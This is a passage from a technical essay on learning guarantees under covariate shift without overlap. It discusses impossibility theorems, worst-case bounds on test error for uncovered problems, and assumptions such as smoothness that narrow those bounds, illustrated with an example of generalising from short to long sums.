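Ben-David and colleagues also describe two tasks, where importance weighting is exactly right for one and exactly wrong for the other. Training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. They are labelled 1 up to 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. (The paper uses a general ε, which is set to 0.1 here.) Test inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1, and H is again the class of thresholds.

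Without weights, the best threshold is 0.7. It mislabels only 10% of training inputs, but it labels every test input 0. With weights, only training inputs above 0.9 count. They all have label 1, so the chosen threshold moves to about 1 and the model labels nearly every test input 1. The learner receives the same data in both tasks, but the test labels are 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Weighting therefore reduces the test error from 100% to almost zero in the first task and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the second.

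The second task breaks the covariate shift assumption, because an input of 0.95 has label 1 in training and label 0 in the test. It is therefore not a counterexample to importance weighting under covariate shift and overlap, where the weighting identity holds. It shows only that a learner cannot tell from unlabelled test inputs whether the labels have changed. The distance d is the same in both tasks. The paper gives d as 1 − ε, which omits the factor of 2 in its definition, so the correct value for ε = 0.1 is 1.8. The joint error λ is 0.2 when weighting succeeds and 0.1 when it fails, so a small λ does not indicate whether a learner should use weights.

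The proof of Theorem 1 combines this pair with the odd and even points. Between 0.9 and 1, it restricts training inputs to odd points, still labelled 1, and test inputs to even points. The test labels can again be all 1 or all 0, and a good joint threshold exists either way, at 1 or at 0.7. But covariate shift now holds in both cases, because no test input occurs in training.

### Overlap with negligible probability

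Ben-David and colleagues argue that the phenomena in these constructions don't arise merely from omitting overlap, a standard condition that many authors assume along with covariate shift. They say one can give every omitted point some very small training probability without changing the phenomena.

As with the rare long sums, a sample of ordinary size is unlikely to contain any of these points. If their total training probability is η, a labelled sample of size n contains none of them with probability at least 1 − nη, and the data are then the same under both rules. For one of the rules, the learner has a test error of at least 1/2 with probability at least (1 − nη)/2. If η is one in a billion and n is a million, this lower bound is 49.95%, compared with 50% when there is no overlap. The original theorems hold for all sample sizes, but this version gives a useful bound only while n is well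 below 1/η.

### Sample sizes that grow with the number of possible problems

Even with full overlap and small weights, learning can require very large samples, as *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proved. When the domain is much larger than the labelled and unlabelled samples, the same problem will rarely appear in both, so almost any pattern of labels is compatible with covariate shift.

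Their theorem, as Ben-David (2012) states it in the slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, assumes covariate shift and a density ratio of at most 2. The learner also knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect classifier for the test distribution. Even so, for every finite set X of possible inputs there is such a class for which no algorithm can guarantee error at most ε with probability 1 − δ if the labelled and unlabelled samples together number fewer than

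√((1 − 2(ε + δ))·|X|)

where ε + δ < 1/2. There are 8.1 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. For a domain of that size, a guarantee of 10% error with 90% confidence would take about 7 billion examples in the worst case.

The difficulty comes from the Left/Right problem, in which the inputs are split arbitrarily into two equal halves, one labelled 0 and the other 1. Training problems come from both halves and test problems from only one. Either "always 0" or "always 1" is therefore perfect on the test, and the learner only has to determine which half the test problems come from. The samples provide no evidence of this until some input appears in both. As in the birthday problem, that takes on the order of the square root of |X| draws, where |X| is the number of inputs.

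Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, object that this task is hard even when the training distribution S and the test distribution T are the same. If the split is arbitrary, a learner can only guess the label of an unseen input and will be wrong half the time, so reducing the error to 10% would take about 1.6 times as many labelled draws as there are inputs. They prove that any class learnable in the ordinary sense stays learnable under covariate shift, with only a polynomial increase in training examples, if S covers T and the density ratio is bounded.

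The two results are compatible because they assume different prior knowledge. According to Ben-David's slides, if the density ratio is at most B, then R_T ≤ B·R_S for every classifier. A learner that knows a class containing a perfect classifier for the training problems can make R_S arbitrarily small, and therefore R_T too, without any unlabelled data. In the Left/Right task, the known class contains a perfect classifier only for the test problems, and both classifiers in the class get half the training problems wrong.

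Unlabelled test problems help in some of these cases. Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which an almost matching number of examples is enough. Most of these examples can be unlabelled, and the labelled sample needs only its usual size. But these benefits depend on matching test problems to labelled training problems, which is impossible for problems outside the training support. The density ratio has no finite bound there, so R_T ≤ B·R_S gives no information.

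### The best worst-case error

The figure of 1/2 assumes two possible labels. Suppose each uncovered problem has k possible answers and nothing restricts which is correct. Take k labelling rules that agree on the training support and give k different answers to every uncovered problem. The model's answer to each uncovered problem is right under exactly one rule. Its k error rates on the uncovered problems therefore add to k − 1, and at least one of them is 1 − 1/k or more.

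This lower bound is tight, because guessing uniformly at random among the k answers has an expected error of exactly 1 − 1/k under every rule. The best worst-case error on uncovered problems is therefore 1/2 for yes-or-no questions and 3/4 for multiple choice with four options. For open answers it is close to 1. The sum of two six-digit numbers, for example, has about 1.8 million possible values. In the original addition example, where the model must produce the sum, the best guarantee on the total test error is therefore only slightly better than c + m.

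These figures are the best guarantees any learner can achieve before the labelling rule is fixed. In the worst case, a given model that always returns the same answer to the same problem is wrong on every uncovered problem, because some labelling rule makes all its answers to those problems incorrect.

### Whether the labelling rule has changed

One might hope for a guarantee if the labelling rule does not change between easy and hard problems. Many error bounds include a term for this change, often called concept shift. If f_S is the training rule and f_T the test rule, the term is the average of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| over one of the two input distributions.

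Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this average can be undefined when the training and test supports differ. The training distribution does not determine label probabilities on a set of inputs with training probability zero, because changing the labels there leaves the distribution unchanged. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), Chen and Xia state as a lemma that if the test support extends beyond the training support, the test average of the training label probabilities is arbitrary.

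In the yes-or-no version of the addition example, f_S could be ordinary arithmetic at every length, which gives an average change of 0 over the test distribution, or it could equally be rule g′, which gives 0.5. Both rules describe the training distribution perfectly, so nothing about S determines which one is the training rule for long sums. The average change over training problems is well defined here and equals 0, because every short sum also occurs in the test, but it does not measure the change on long sums. When the supports only partly overlap, so that some training problems never occur in the test either, both averages are undefined.

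Chen and Xia propose a replacement based on optimal transport, a way of pairing the inputs of two distributions so that paired inputs are close together on average. They compare the label of each training input with the label of its test partner, which is well defined with or without overlap. However, estimating the difference requires labels for test problems. The measure also counts label differences that don't come from a change of rule. If a model must add numbers, for example, a short problem and its longer partner have different correct totals, so the measured shift is positive even though arithmetic is the same at every length.

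### Are such labellings realistic?

For addition, we can exclude rule g′ because we know what addition is, but that knowledge did not come from the training sums. A guarantee that relies on it must include it as an assumption. This is also the reply to a critic who might dismiss the argument as being only about absurd labellings, such as arithmetic rules that reverse at six digits.

Some of the rules that fit the easy problems are also quite simple. For example, the rule "add the last five digits of each number and ignore the rest" gives the right total for every training sum but the wrong total for every longer one, because it drops at least one nonzero leading digit. The assumption must therefore exclude simple wrong rules as well as strange labellings.

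*Rural Readiness* (2026) considers learning from several training domains and keeps every classifier in a given class whose error on each domain is below a threshold. Without an assumption that relates these domains to a new one, the training evidence supports a uniform guarantee on the new domain no better than the error there of the worst remaining classifier. An assumption improves the guarantee only if it rules out that classifier.

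*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a class of three yes-or-no rules can lack a learning guarantee. At least two of the three rules must agree on each input, because there are only two possible answers. If there are infinitely many inputs, some pair of rules agrees on infinitely many of them. A training distribution with infinite support can be confined to those inputs, and its samples then never distinguish the two rules. If the test distribution gives every input positive probability, then for every learner there is a target rule on which its error exceeds some fixed positive amount with probability at least 1/2, however large the sample. When the training distribution also gives every input positive probability, a finite class has a guarantee, with one sample size that works for all its rules.

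In this theorem, an adversary chooses which problems appear in training, whereas real training sets usually contain easy problems for reasons unrelated to the learner. Ordering problems by length may well reveal the right rule early. But Yang and colleagues show that a guarantee for one ordering, such as length, does not necessarily hold for another, such as depth of reasoning, even for the same class of models, so the guarantee depends on both the class and how problems are split between training and test.

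Ben-David and colleagues suggest that a useful assumption should have a precise mathematical form, be strong enough to yield a guarantee, and let an expert in the subject judge whether it holds. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) cites their theorems to show that some relationship between the training and test distributions is necessary. It then states its own condition, in the spirit of Occam's razor, based on rules that depend on few features.

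### An assumption about hidden features

Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, assume that some unknown feature map connects the two distributions, even if their supports are completely different. The learner knows a collection of candidate maps. According to the 2024 preprint by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at least one of them must meet three conditions:

- It keeps all the information needed for the best possible predictions on S, and it leaves a gap between training problems with different best answers.
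- It places every test problem close to some training problem, at less than half the width of that gap.
- Whenever it places a training problem and a test problem that close together, the two have the same best answer.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a sum is even. The map that keeps only the last digit of each number meets all three conditions. It keeps the information that determines the answer, every pair of last digits in the test also occurs in training, and equal last digits imply equal answers. A learner given the right map can label each test problem by its nearest training problems in feature space, and its error approaches the best possible as the training set grows.

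However, the learner may not know which map is right, and the 2024 preprint shows what data can identify it. In its example, each input has two coordinates, x and y, and the learner knows that one of them is enough for perfect predictions on both S and T. If x predicts the training labels badly, labelled training problems are enough to reject it. If both coordinates predict the training labels well but test inputs lie far from training inputs along x, unlabelled test problems are enough to reject x. If both coordinates predict the training labels well and test inputs lie close to training inputs along each, but the coordinates imply different test labels, only labelled test problems can show which coordinate is right.

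In the general theorems, labelled easy problems and unlabelled hard ones suffice if every candidate map that meets the first two conditions also meets the third. If some map meets the first two but is incorrect, the indistinguishability argument applies again. For every learner, one can relabel the test problems without changing the training labels so that the assumption still holds but, with a fixed positive probability, the learner's error exceeds the best possible by a fixed amount, even for arbitrarily large samples. Unlabelled problems can be used to test the second condition, which concerns only where inputs lie, but not the third, which concerns the answers to hard problems.

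Even then, the assumption reduces the number of hard labels needed. The learner needs them only to choose among maps and can learn the rest from the easy problems. The number of hard labels needed to come within ε of the best possible error grows roughly as the distance dimension divided by ε². The distance dimension measures how many different patterns of near and far the candidate maps can produce. It is at most about 100 if the map selects 10 of 1,000 coordinates. For general linear maps on 1,000 coordinates, the preprint's upper bound is a million, so a vague idea of the right features may save few labels.

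## Bounds that count every unseen problem as an error

If we assign the largest possible loss to every uncovered problem, we can bound the test error without assuming anything about the answers to those problems. The bound is weak unless the uncovered mass m is small.

### The worst-case interval

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and M, so that M = 1 for the 0-1 loss. Let c be the part of the test risk that comes from covered problems. Under covariate shift, c equals E_S[w(x)·L(x)], which the weighted training problems can estimate. The whole test risk is

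R_T = c + Σ_{x: S(x)=0} T(x)·L(x)

Each L(x) in the sum lies between 0 and M, and the probabilities T(x) in it add up to m. Therefore

c ≤ R_T ≤ c + M·m

In the addition example, a model that gets 2% of short sums wrong has c = 1% and m = 0.5, so its test error lies between 1% and 51%.

This interval is sharp, meaning no narrower one is valid under the same assumptions. To prove this for the 0-1 loss, fix a model and a number p between 0 and 1. Let the right answer to each uncovered problem be the model's answer with probability 1 − p and some other answer with probability p. The model then has an error rate of p on uncovered problems, and its test risk is c + p·m. Covariate shift holds for every p, because the answers to covered problems stay the same. The labelled training problems and unlabelled test problems also have the same distribution for every p. As p goes from 0 to 1, the test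 risk takes every value in the interval, so a valid interval must contain them all.

If each problem must have a single right answer, we can instead choose a set of uncovered problems and make the model wrong on exactly those. This reaches both ends of the interval and, in the addition example, comes extremely close to every value between them. For other losses, the interval is sharp if every uncovered problem has one possible answer with loss 0 and another with loss M. This condition can fail for M = 1 under squared loss with answers between 0 and 1. A model that always outputs 0.5 never has a loss above 0.25, so using M = 1 would overstate the risk.

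In the yes-or-no version of the example, flipping a coin on every long sum would give a test error of exactly 26% instead of an interval, but it would rule out doing well on those sums.

More training data improves only the estimate of c. With 10,000 labelled sums, the upper end is at most 0.6 percentage points above its estimate with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, while m contributes 50 points. The next table keeps the model's error at 2% for each training length and varies only the share of long sums in the test.

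| Uncovered mass m | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 51% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

The upper end is 2% + 98%·m, so the guarantee weakens linearly as m grows. To guarantee a test error of at most 5%, m must be no more than about 3%. When the supports are disjoint, the interval contains every possible error rate and the labelled data make no difference. Levels 4 and 5 make up just over half of MATH. If we count them as uncovered, a model trained on levels 1 to 3 cannot have a guaranteed error rate below that share on the whole collection, even if it makes no mistakes on those three levels.

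### Manski's bounds for missing outcomes

The same interval is familiar in econometrics. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1989) studies how to estimate the average of an outcome when the sample is random but the outcome is missing for some of its members. It shows that limits on the outcome's possible values are enough to bound its average. For example, suppose 80% of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and half of those who answer say yes. Then between 40% and 60% of the whole sample would say yes, because the missing 20% could all have said no or all have said yes.

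*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a 2020 review, calls these bounds worst-case because they give the widest range consistent with the data.

 

In earlier related work, Gastwirth (1972) and Cowell (1991) bounded the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from data that gave each household's income bracket but not its exact income. For outcomes scored from 1 to M, *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proves that the interval has width (M − 1) times the probability of a missing outcome, and that every other valid interval contains it.

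An uncovered test problem is like a person who did not answer the survey, and the model's loss on it is like the missing outcome. But a survey records the outcomes of the people who do answer, whereas here nobody observes the loss on any test problem. The interval makes no assumptions about the uncovered problems, but the estimate of c comes from training problems, so it still depends on covariate shift and accurate weights.

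Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, applied Manski's idea to missing support. They estimate how well a new decision policy would perform, using records from an old policy that never took certain actions in certain cases. They split the new policy's value into a part that the records determine and a part that they do not. They estimate the first part by weighting and bound the second with the lowest and highest possible outcomes. As the sample grows, the probability that the interval contains the true value, give or take any small margin, approaches 1. (Their main results narrow the interval by also assuming that outcomes vary smoothly.)

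Khan and colleagues know where overlap fails because they know how likely the old policy was to take each action. For word problems or code, someone must first estimate which problems are uncovered. Mistaking an uncovered problem for a covered one makes the upper bound on error too low.

### A bound for randomly chosen classifiers

*A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2016) gives a bound for yes-or-no tasks that includes a worst-case term. PAC-Bayesian theory studies predictors that combine many classifiers from a set H, weighted by a distribution ρ. The bound is on the Gibbs risk, the expected error when one draws a classifier at random from ρ for each problem.

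Suppose we draw two classifiers independently and give them the same question. If they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, both are right or both are wrong. The Gibbs risk is therefore half the probability that they disagree plus the probability that both are wrong. Unlabelled test problems are enough to estimate the first probability, D_T, because disagreement does not depend on the right answer. The second needs labels, so the bound uses e_S, the probability that both classifiers are wrong on a training problem:

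Gibbs risk under T ≤ D_T/2 + β_q·(e_S)^(1−1/q) + η

The factor β_q corrects for the difference between the distributions on covered problems. Under covariate shift, it equals (E_S[w^q])^(1/q). As q goes to infinity, β_q approaches the largest weight and the exponent in the bound approaches 1. The paper allows any q > 0, but its proof uses Hölder's inequality, which requires q > 1.

The last term, η, is m multiplied by the highest error rate that any classifier in H has on the uncovered problems. Measuring that error rate requires hard labels, but it cannot exceed 1, so η is at most m.

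If ρ puts all its weight on one classifier that gets 2% of short sums wrong, the bound matches the simple interval. There is no disagreement, the largest weight is 0.5, and the total is at most 0.5 × 2% + 50% = 51%. With several classifiers, the bound can be looser. Suppose they make the same mistakes on short sums but split evenly on every long one. Half of them are wrong on each long sum, so the Gibbs risk is exactly 26%. But the disagreement D_T is 0.25, which adds 12.5 points to the bound, so it can reach 63.5%. The bound is looser because it counts disagreement on long sums in the first term and counts the same sums again in η.

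A weighted majority vote has at most twice the Gibbs risk, so the linear-classifier version of the bound contains 2η. In the addition example, this term alone can be 100%. Germain and colleagues assume that the uncovered region is small. Their learning algorithm leaves out η, which does not depend on ρ, and minimises a combination of the other two terms and a complexity penalty. Reducing D_T makes the classifiers agree more on hard problems, but they may agree on wrong answers.

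### A threshold on the training density

A problem with a training probability of one in a billion adds nothing to η, but it can make β_q enormous. Johansson and colleagues deal with rare and missing problems together by setting a threshold ε on the training density. Their truncated weights are

w_ε(x) = T(x)/S(x) if S(x) ≥ ε, and 1 otherwise

The charge for poorly covered problems uses what they call the support sufficiency divergence:

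d_ε(S‖T) = Σ [T(x) − S(x)], over all x with S(x) < ε and T(x) ≥ S(x)

The bound is then

R_T ≤ E_S[w_ε(x)·L(x)] + M·d_ε(S‖T)

Above the threshold, weighting works as usual. Below it, T(x)·L(x) equals S(x)·L(x) + [T(x) − S(x)]·L(x). The weight of 1 accounts for the first part. The second part is at most M·[T(x) − S(x)] if T(x) ≥ S(x), and at most zero otherwise. A further term appears if the model predicts from features that discard information.

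The order of S and T matters because the divergence is not symmetric. One lemma in the paper puts the test distribution first, but the definition, the main theorem and the proofs require the training distribution first. In the addition example, digits within a length follow the same distribution in S and T, so we can apply the threshold to the probability of each length. For any ε up to 0.1, the correct order gives a divergence of 0.5 and a bound of 51%. The lemma's order gives a divergence of 0 and a bound of 1%, which is false for a model that fails on long sums.

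When overlap is limited, the choice of ε trades variance against the error added by counting problems as wrong. Suppose lengths 6 to 10 have training probabilities of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 and 0.000001, and lengths 1 to 5 share the rest equally. Every length from 1 to 10 still has probability 0.1 in the test. The model gets 2% of short sums and 60% of long sums wrong, so its true test error is 31%. The table gives the expected value of the bound and the standard deviation of its estimate from 10,000 training sums.

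| Threshold ε | Long sums above the threshold | Expected bound | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | 50.6% | 0.1 points |
| 0.005 | length 6 | 47.0% | 0.8 points |
| 0.0005 | lengths 6–7 | 43.0% | 2.6 points |
| 0.00005 | lengths 6–8 | 39.0% | 8.2 points |
| 0.000005 | lengths 6–9 | 35.0% | 26 points |
| 0.0000005 | lengths 6–10 | 31.0% | 82 points |

The estimate at the lowest threshold is right on average but useless at this sample size, because a training set of 10,000 sums has a 99% chance of containing no ten-digit sums. When it contains none, the estimate omits the errors on those sums and adds nothing to make up for them. If we add two standard deviations to each bound as a safety margin, the lowest total is about 48%, at ε = 0.0005.

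Johansson and colleagues also use the divergence to criticise methods that try to make the training and test densities alike. They compare two pairs of distributions, and the training support covers the test support only in the first pair. Yet the maximum mean discrepancy, a common measure of the distance between distributions, is smaller for the second pair. With ε = 0.2, the support sufficiency divergence is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

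### Bounds that add a divergence and a joint error

A better-known bound has no separate charge for uncovered problems. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that every classifier h in a class H satisfies

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + d/2 + λ

As in the impossibility theorems, d is the distance between the input distributions that classifiers in H can detect, and λ is the best joint classifier's total error on S and T. The proof compares h with that classifier, h*. If h is wrong on a test problem, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The probability that they disagree is at most d/2 higher under T than under S. On a training problem they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The test error of h is therefore at most R_S(h) + d/2 + λ.

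This bound can be small even when the supports are disjoint. In the earlier example of odd and even points, suppose the six training points are labelled 0 and the six test points lie between them. A classifier that labels everything 0 has no training error, and d/2 is 1/6. The bound is then 17% if the test points are also labelled 0 (λ = 0), but 100% if they are labelled 1 (λ = 5/6). The learner sees the same data in both cases, so the 17% guarantee depends on an assumption about λ that nobody can check without test labels.

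A richer class H is more likely to contain a classifier that does well on both distributions, but it also makes d larger. If H is rich enough for two of its classifiers to disagree on any chosen set of problems, d/2 is 0.5 in the addition example. Even with λ = 0, the bound is then 2% + 50% = 52%, slightly worse than the 51% from the simple interval. For such a class, the bound can never be lower than c + m, because it holds for every labelling of the uncovered problems, including one that makes the classifier wrong on all of them.

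In *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017) present their support-based bound alongside one of this second type. The second bound is the training risk plus half the difference between the classifiers' disagreement rates in S and T, plus |e_T − e_S|, where e_T and e_S are the probabilities that two classifiers are both wrong on a test problem and on a training problem, respectively. They assume that |e_T − e_S| is small and neglect it in practice. For a single classifier, disagreement is zero and the bound reduces to R_T ≤ R_S + |R_T − R_S|, which is true of any two numbers.

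### Estimating error with an overlap-aware critic

Rosenfeld and Garg proposed a more practical approach in 2023, called disagreement discrepancy or Dis². Given a trained model, they train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with it on training inputs and disagree with it on test inputs. The critic's discrepancy is its rate of disagreement with the model on test inputs minus its rate on training inputs. Adding the model's training error and a margin for sampling error gives a bound on the test error. The bound is valid if the true labelling rule's discrepancy with the model is no larger than the critic's.

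Where training and test inputs overlap, the critic must agree and disagree with the model on similar inputs. In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) found that this makes critics needlessly pessimistic. Their method, overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, trains a domain classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs, then multiplies each test input's disagreement loss by the estimated probability that the input comes from the test set. With equal numbers of training and test sums, an ideal domain classifier would give a short test sum a weight of 1/3 and a long one a weight of 1, so disagreement on short sums would count less in the critic's training. The method assumes that, within the overlap, the model's errors contribute no more to the test risk than to the training risk.

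Mishra and Liu tested ODD on ten image benchmarks, using linear critics on either the model's internal features or its logits (the raw scores it gives each class). The table shows results for models that were not trained to make training and test features look alike. A bound is valid if the predicted accuracy is no higher than the true accuracy.

| Method | Mean error of predicted accuracy | Valid bounds |
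|---|---|---|
| Dis², features | 28.4 points | 100% |
| ODD, features | 25.4 points | 98.9% |
| Dis², logits | 15.3 points | 98.9% |
| ODD, logits | 11.9 points | 93.4% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.6 points | 28.6% |

ODD's bounds were closer to the true accuracy than those of Dis² but were valid less often. The last method in the table, which predicts accuracy from the model's confidence, was closest on average but usually overestimated accuracy. The sampling margin for Dis² and ODD allowed a 1% chance of failure, so ODD's 6.6% failure rate on logits suggests that its assumptions did not always hold. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap. When training had pushed the features of the two sets to be similar, only 73% of ODD's bounds on logits were valid.

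The experiments also included one language task, classifying online comments as toxic or not. The test comments were those labeled "black" in the dataset, and the training comments came from the rest. Accuracy was about 75% on held-out comments without that label and 65% on the test comments. Dis² predicted a test accuracy of at least 58%, and ODD predicted at least 63%.

These experiments involve changes in subpopulation or setting, not splits between easy and hard problems. ODD can give tighter bounds than counting every uncovered input as an error, because a linear critic may be unable to disagree with the model on all of those inputs. Restricting the critic to linear functions is an assumption about hard problems. An unrestricted critic could agree with the model on all short sums and disagree on all long ones, and the bound would return to 52% before adding the sampling margin.

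### Is the full charge too pessimistic?

Statisticians have often found worst-case bounds too wide to use. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran tried them on surveys with missing data in 1953 but abandoned them because the results were often very conservative. Worst-case bounds on a treatment's average effect also often include zero, according to the book, so they don't show whether the treatment helps or harms.

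An example from machine learning raises similar doubts. Johansson and colleagues discuss models that learn from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits on plain backgrounds, and are tested on MNIST-M, where the digits appear over colour photographs. The supports are disjoint, so the worst-case bound allows 100% error, but earlier work had reached over 55% accuracy using only the labelled plain digits and over 80% when it also used unlabelled test images.

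The bound is correct despite these successes. The interval is sharp, so any narrower one needs an assumption about the uncovered problems. A model need not be bizarre to reach the worst case. The rule that adds only the last five digits of each number has a test error of 50%, which equals the upper end of its interval.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends starting with the analysis that makes no assumptions, because its conclusions are the most credible. One can then see how much each added assumption narrows the interval. If someone guarantees a test error of at most 5% for the model whose interval runs from 1% to 51%, their assumptions about long sums must rule out the other 46 points.

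The upper end alone can also hide useful information. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) calls Manski's approach principled but objects that researchers often report only the bounds, and recommends also reporting the estimate for the group the data cover. An upper end of 51% could describe a model that gets 2% of covered problems wrong when half the test is uncovered, or one that gets 51% wrong when the whole test is covered. Reporting the covered error rate and m separately distinguishes these cases.

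The term M·m is the same for every model, so it doesn't help in choosing between them, and minimising the upper bound is the same as importance-weighted training. The bound can still be a good enough guarantee for a given model when m is small. If 1% of test sums were long, the model with 2% error on short sums would have a test error of at most about 3%, even if it got every long sum wrong.

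## Assumptions that narrow the worst-case bound

Any guarantee below 51% in the addition example requires an assumption about the long sums. A fairly weak assumption is that the model's error rate changes gradually as sums get longer. A much stronger one is that the right answers follow a known formula with a few unknown numbers. Stronger assumptions give tighter guarantees. Labelled easy problems can sometimes show that an assumption is false, but cannot show that it holds for hard problems.

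### Error rates that change gradually

A function is Lipschitz with constant K if its values at any two points differ by at most K times the distance between them. Suppose the distance between two sums is the difference in their lengths, and the model's error rate changes by at most 4 percentage points per digit. If the error rate is 2% at length 5, it is at most 6% at length 6, 10% at length 7, and so on up to 22% at length 10. These five limits average 14%. Long sums make up half the test, so the test error is at most 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 14% = 8%, compared with 51% without the assumption. The lower bound stays at 1% because the error rate could fall to zero at length 6.

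This assumption is about the loss of one fixed model, so another model trained on the same sums may need a different K. It applies to the average loss at each length, not to the loss on a single sum, which is either 0 or 1 and can jump between two sums that differ in one digit.

The calculation is a simple case of the method that Khan and colleagues developed for decision policies. To bound the part of a new policy's value that the old policy's records do not determine, they assume that the expected outcome is a Lipschitz function of a case's features. They then set up two linear programs whose unknowns are the expected outcomes of the individual cases. The constraints fix the outcome of each covered case at the value v given by a fitted model, and they limit the difference between any two cases' outcomes to K times the distance between the cases. Minimising the average outcome of the uncovered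 cases gives the lower end of the interval, and maximising it gives the upper end.

With n cases, a general solver could need on the order of n⁵ steps. Khan and colleagues found that the solution has a simple formula. The highest outcome allowed for an uncovered case x is

min over covered cases x′ of [v(x′) + K·distance(x, x′)]

and the lowest is the maximum of v(x′) − K·distance(x, x′). If outcomes must lie between 0 and 1, one cuts off the limits there. Constraints between two uncovered cases can be ignored, because a path from a covered case to x through another uncovered case is never shorter than the direct path and so never gives a tighter limit. The formula takes on the order of n² steps.

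As the sample grows, the interval converges to the narrowest one that the assumption allows, but slowly when there are many features. With p features, the mean squared error of each end shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(p+2)), and no other method can do much better. Halving that error takes about 3 times as many cases with one feature and 32 times as many with eight. Points also tend to lie far apart with many features, so even the narrowest interval is wide.

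Khan and colleagues tested the method on real data in which they had created gaps. One experiment used a yeast dataset with eight features, each between 0 and 1, and four classes. An action was a guess at the class, and the outcome was 1 if the guess was right. The new policy sampled its guesses from the probabilities given by a logistic regression. The old policy did the same but never guessed a class with a probability below 5%. The table shows how often the interval contained the new policy's true value, give or take 0.01.

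| Constant K | 1,000 cases | 5,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 85.9% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 64.6% | 89.7% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 70.6% | 93.1% | 98.4% |
| No limit | 75.0% | 95.6% | 99.2% |

For K = 1 and K = 2, the method usually returned no interval in the largest samples. The fitted outcomes of the covered cases varied faster than K allowed, which contradicted the assumption. K = 5 is a mild assumption here, since it lets the expected outcome change from 0 to 1 when a single feature changes by 0.2.

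The other experiment used 10,086 visits to Yahoo's front page, and the outcome was whether the visitor clicked on a featured article. Overlap failed for 4.3% to 16.8% of visits, depending on the new policy, because the new policies would have shown some visitors articles that the old policy never showed them. With K = 1, the intervals were 91.5% narrower than the assumption-free ones for the policy with the fewest overlap failures and 73.5% narrower for the policy with the most. The fitted model's predictions alone overestimated the value of the new policies.

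### Sudden collapse and monotone error

A model that adds only the last five digits of each number breaks the smoothness assumption. If it also gets 2% of short sums wrong, its error rate rises from 2% at length 5 to 100% at length 6. Its test error is then 51%, far above the bound of 8%.

Its error rate is 2% on sums of every length from 1 to 5. This is consistent with any K, including zero, so the results on short sums can't show whether it will fail on longer ones. Khan and colleagues point out that the steepest change among covered cases gives only a lower limit on K, because the outcome may be much less smooth elsewhere. In this example the lower limit is zero, and using it as K would give an unjustified guarantee of at most 2% error on longer sums.

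Khan and colleagues briefly describe an alternative assumption, monotonicity, which for sums means that the error rate never falls as length increases. This assumption allows for a sudden collapse in accuracy, but it narrows the interval less. It implies that the model gets at least 2% of sums wrong at every length above 5, which raises the lower end of the interval from 1% to 2% and leaves the upper end at 51%. Adding a limit of 4 points per digit narrows the interval to between 2% and 8%.

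Monotonicity can lower the upper end only if some labelled problems are harder than the uncovered ones. If the training set also contained ten-digit sums and the model got 12% of them wrong, its error rate on six- to nine-digit sums could not exceed 12%.

We can reject monotonicity if the error rate falls as difficulty rises among the easy problems. This could well happen with a crude measure of difficulty, such as answer length in Kordi and colleagues' results for MMLU-Pro.

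### Overlap within a class of functions

Smoothness is one limit on how the loss can depend on a problem's features. Bruns-Smith and Feller (2022) treat such limits in general in *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights*. They assume that the expected loss belongs to a class of functions, and they consider all weights on the training problems that average 1. For each choice of weights, they find the largest gap between the weighted training average and the test average across all functions in the class. The minimum bias is the smallest such gap that any weights achieve. It is zero under overlap, because weighting by the true density ratio makes the two averages equal for every function. Without overlap, it measures how much the missing support matters for the chosen class.

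In the addition example, if the class contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the minimum bias is m = 0.5, the same as counting every long sum as an error. The bias is smaller if the class contains only functions that change by at most 4 percentage points per digit. The best weights then shift all the weight of the long sums to five-digit sums. The long sums are three digits longer on average, so the minimum bias is 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 points. The weighted estimate is 2%, so the true error is at most 8%, as before.

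Bruns-Smith and Feller argue that this measure is more informative than asking whether overlap holds. If training inputs are uniform between 1 and 2 and test inputs between 1.01 and 2.01, overlap fails, but the minimum bias is only 0.02B for functions with values between −B and B. Two bell curves of width 1 centred at 100 and −100 overlap, so their minimum bias is zero. But finite samples from the two curves would lie far apart, and the minimum bias between the samples would be large for smooth functions.

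They also applied the measure to data on an infant health programme. They wanted to estimate, from the scores of 608 other children, how 139 children in the programme would have scored on a test if they had not taken part. They assumed that the expected score was a smooth function of the children's features, of size at most B. Equal weights had a worst-case bias of 0.102B. The best weights reduced it only to 0.089B and raised the variance by 70%.

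The chi-squared divergence can be adapted in the same way. It can be written as

χ² = sup over f of (E_T[f] − E_S[f])² / Var_S(f)

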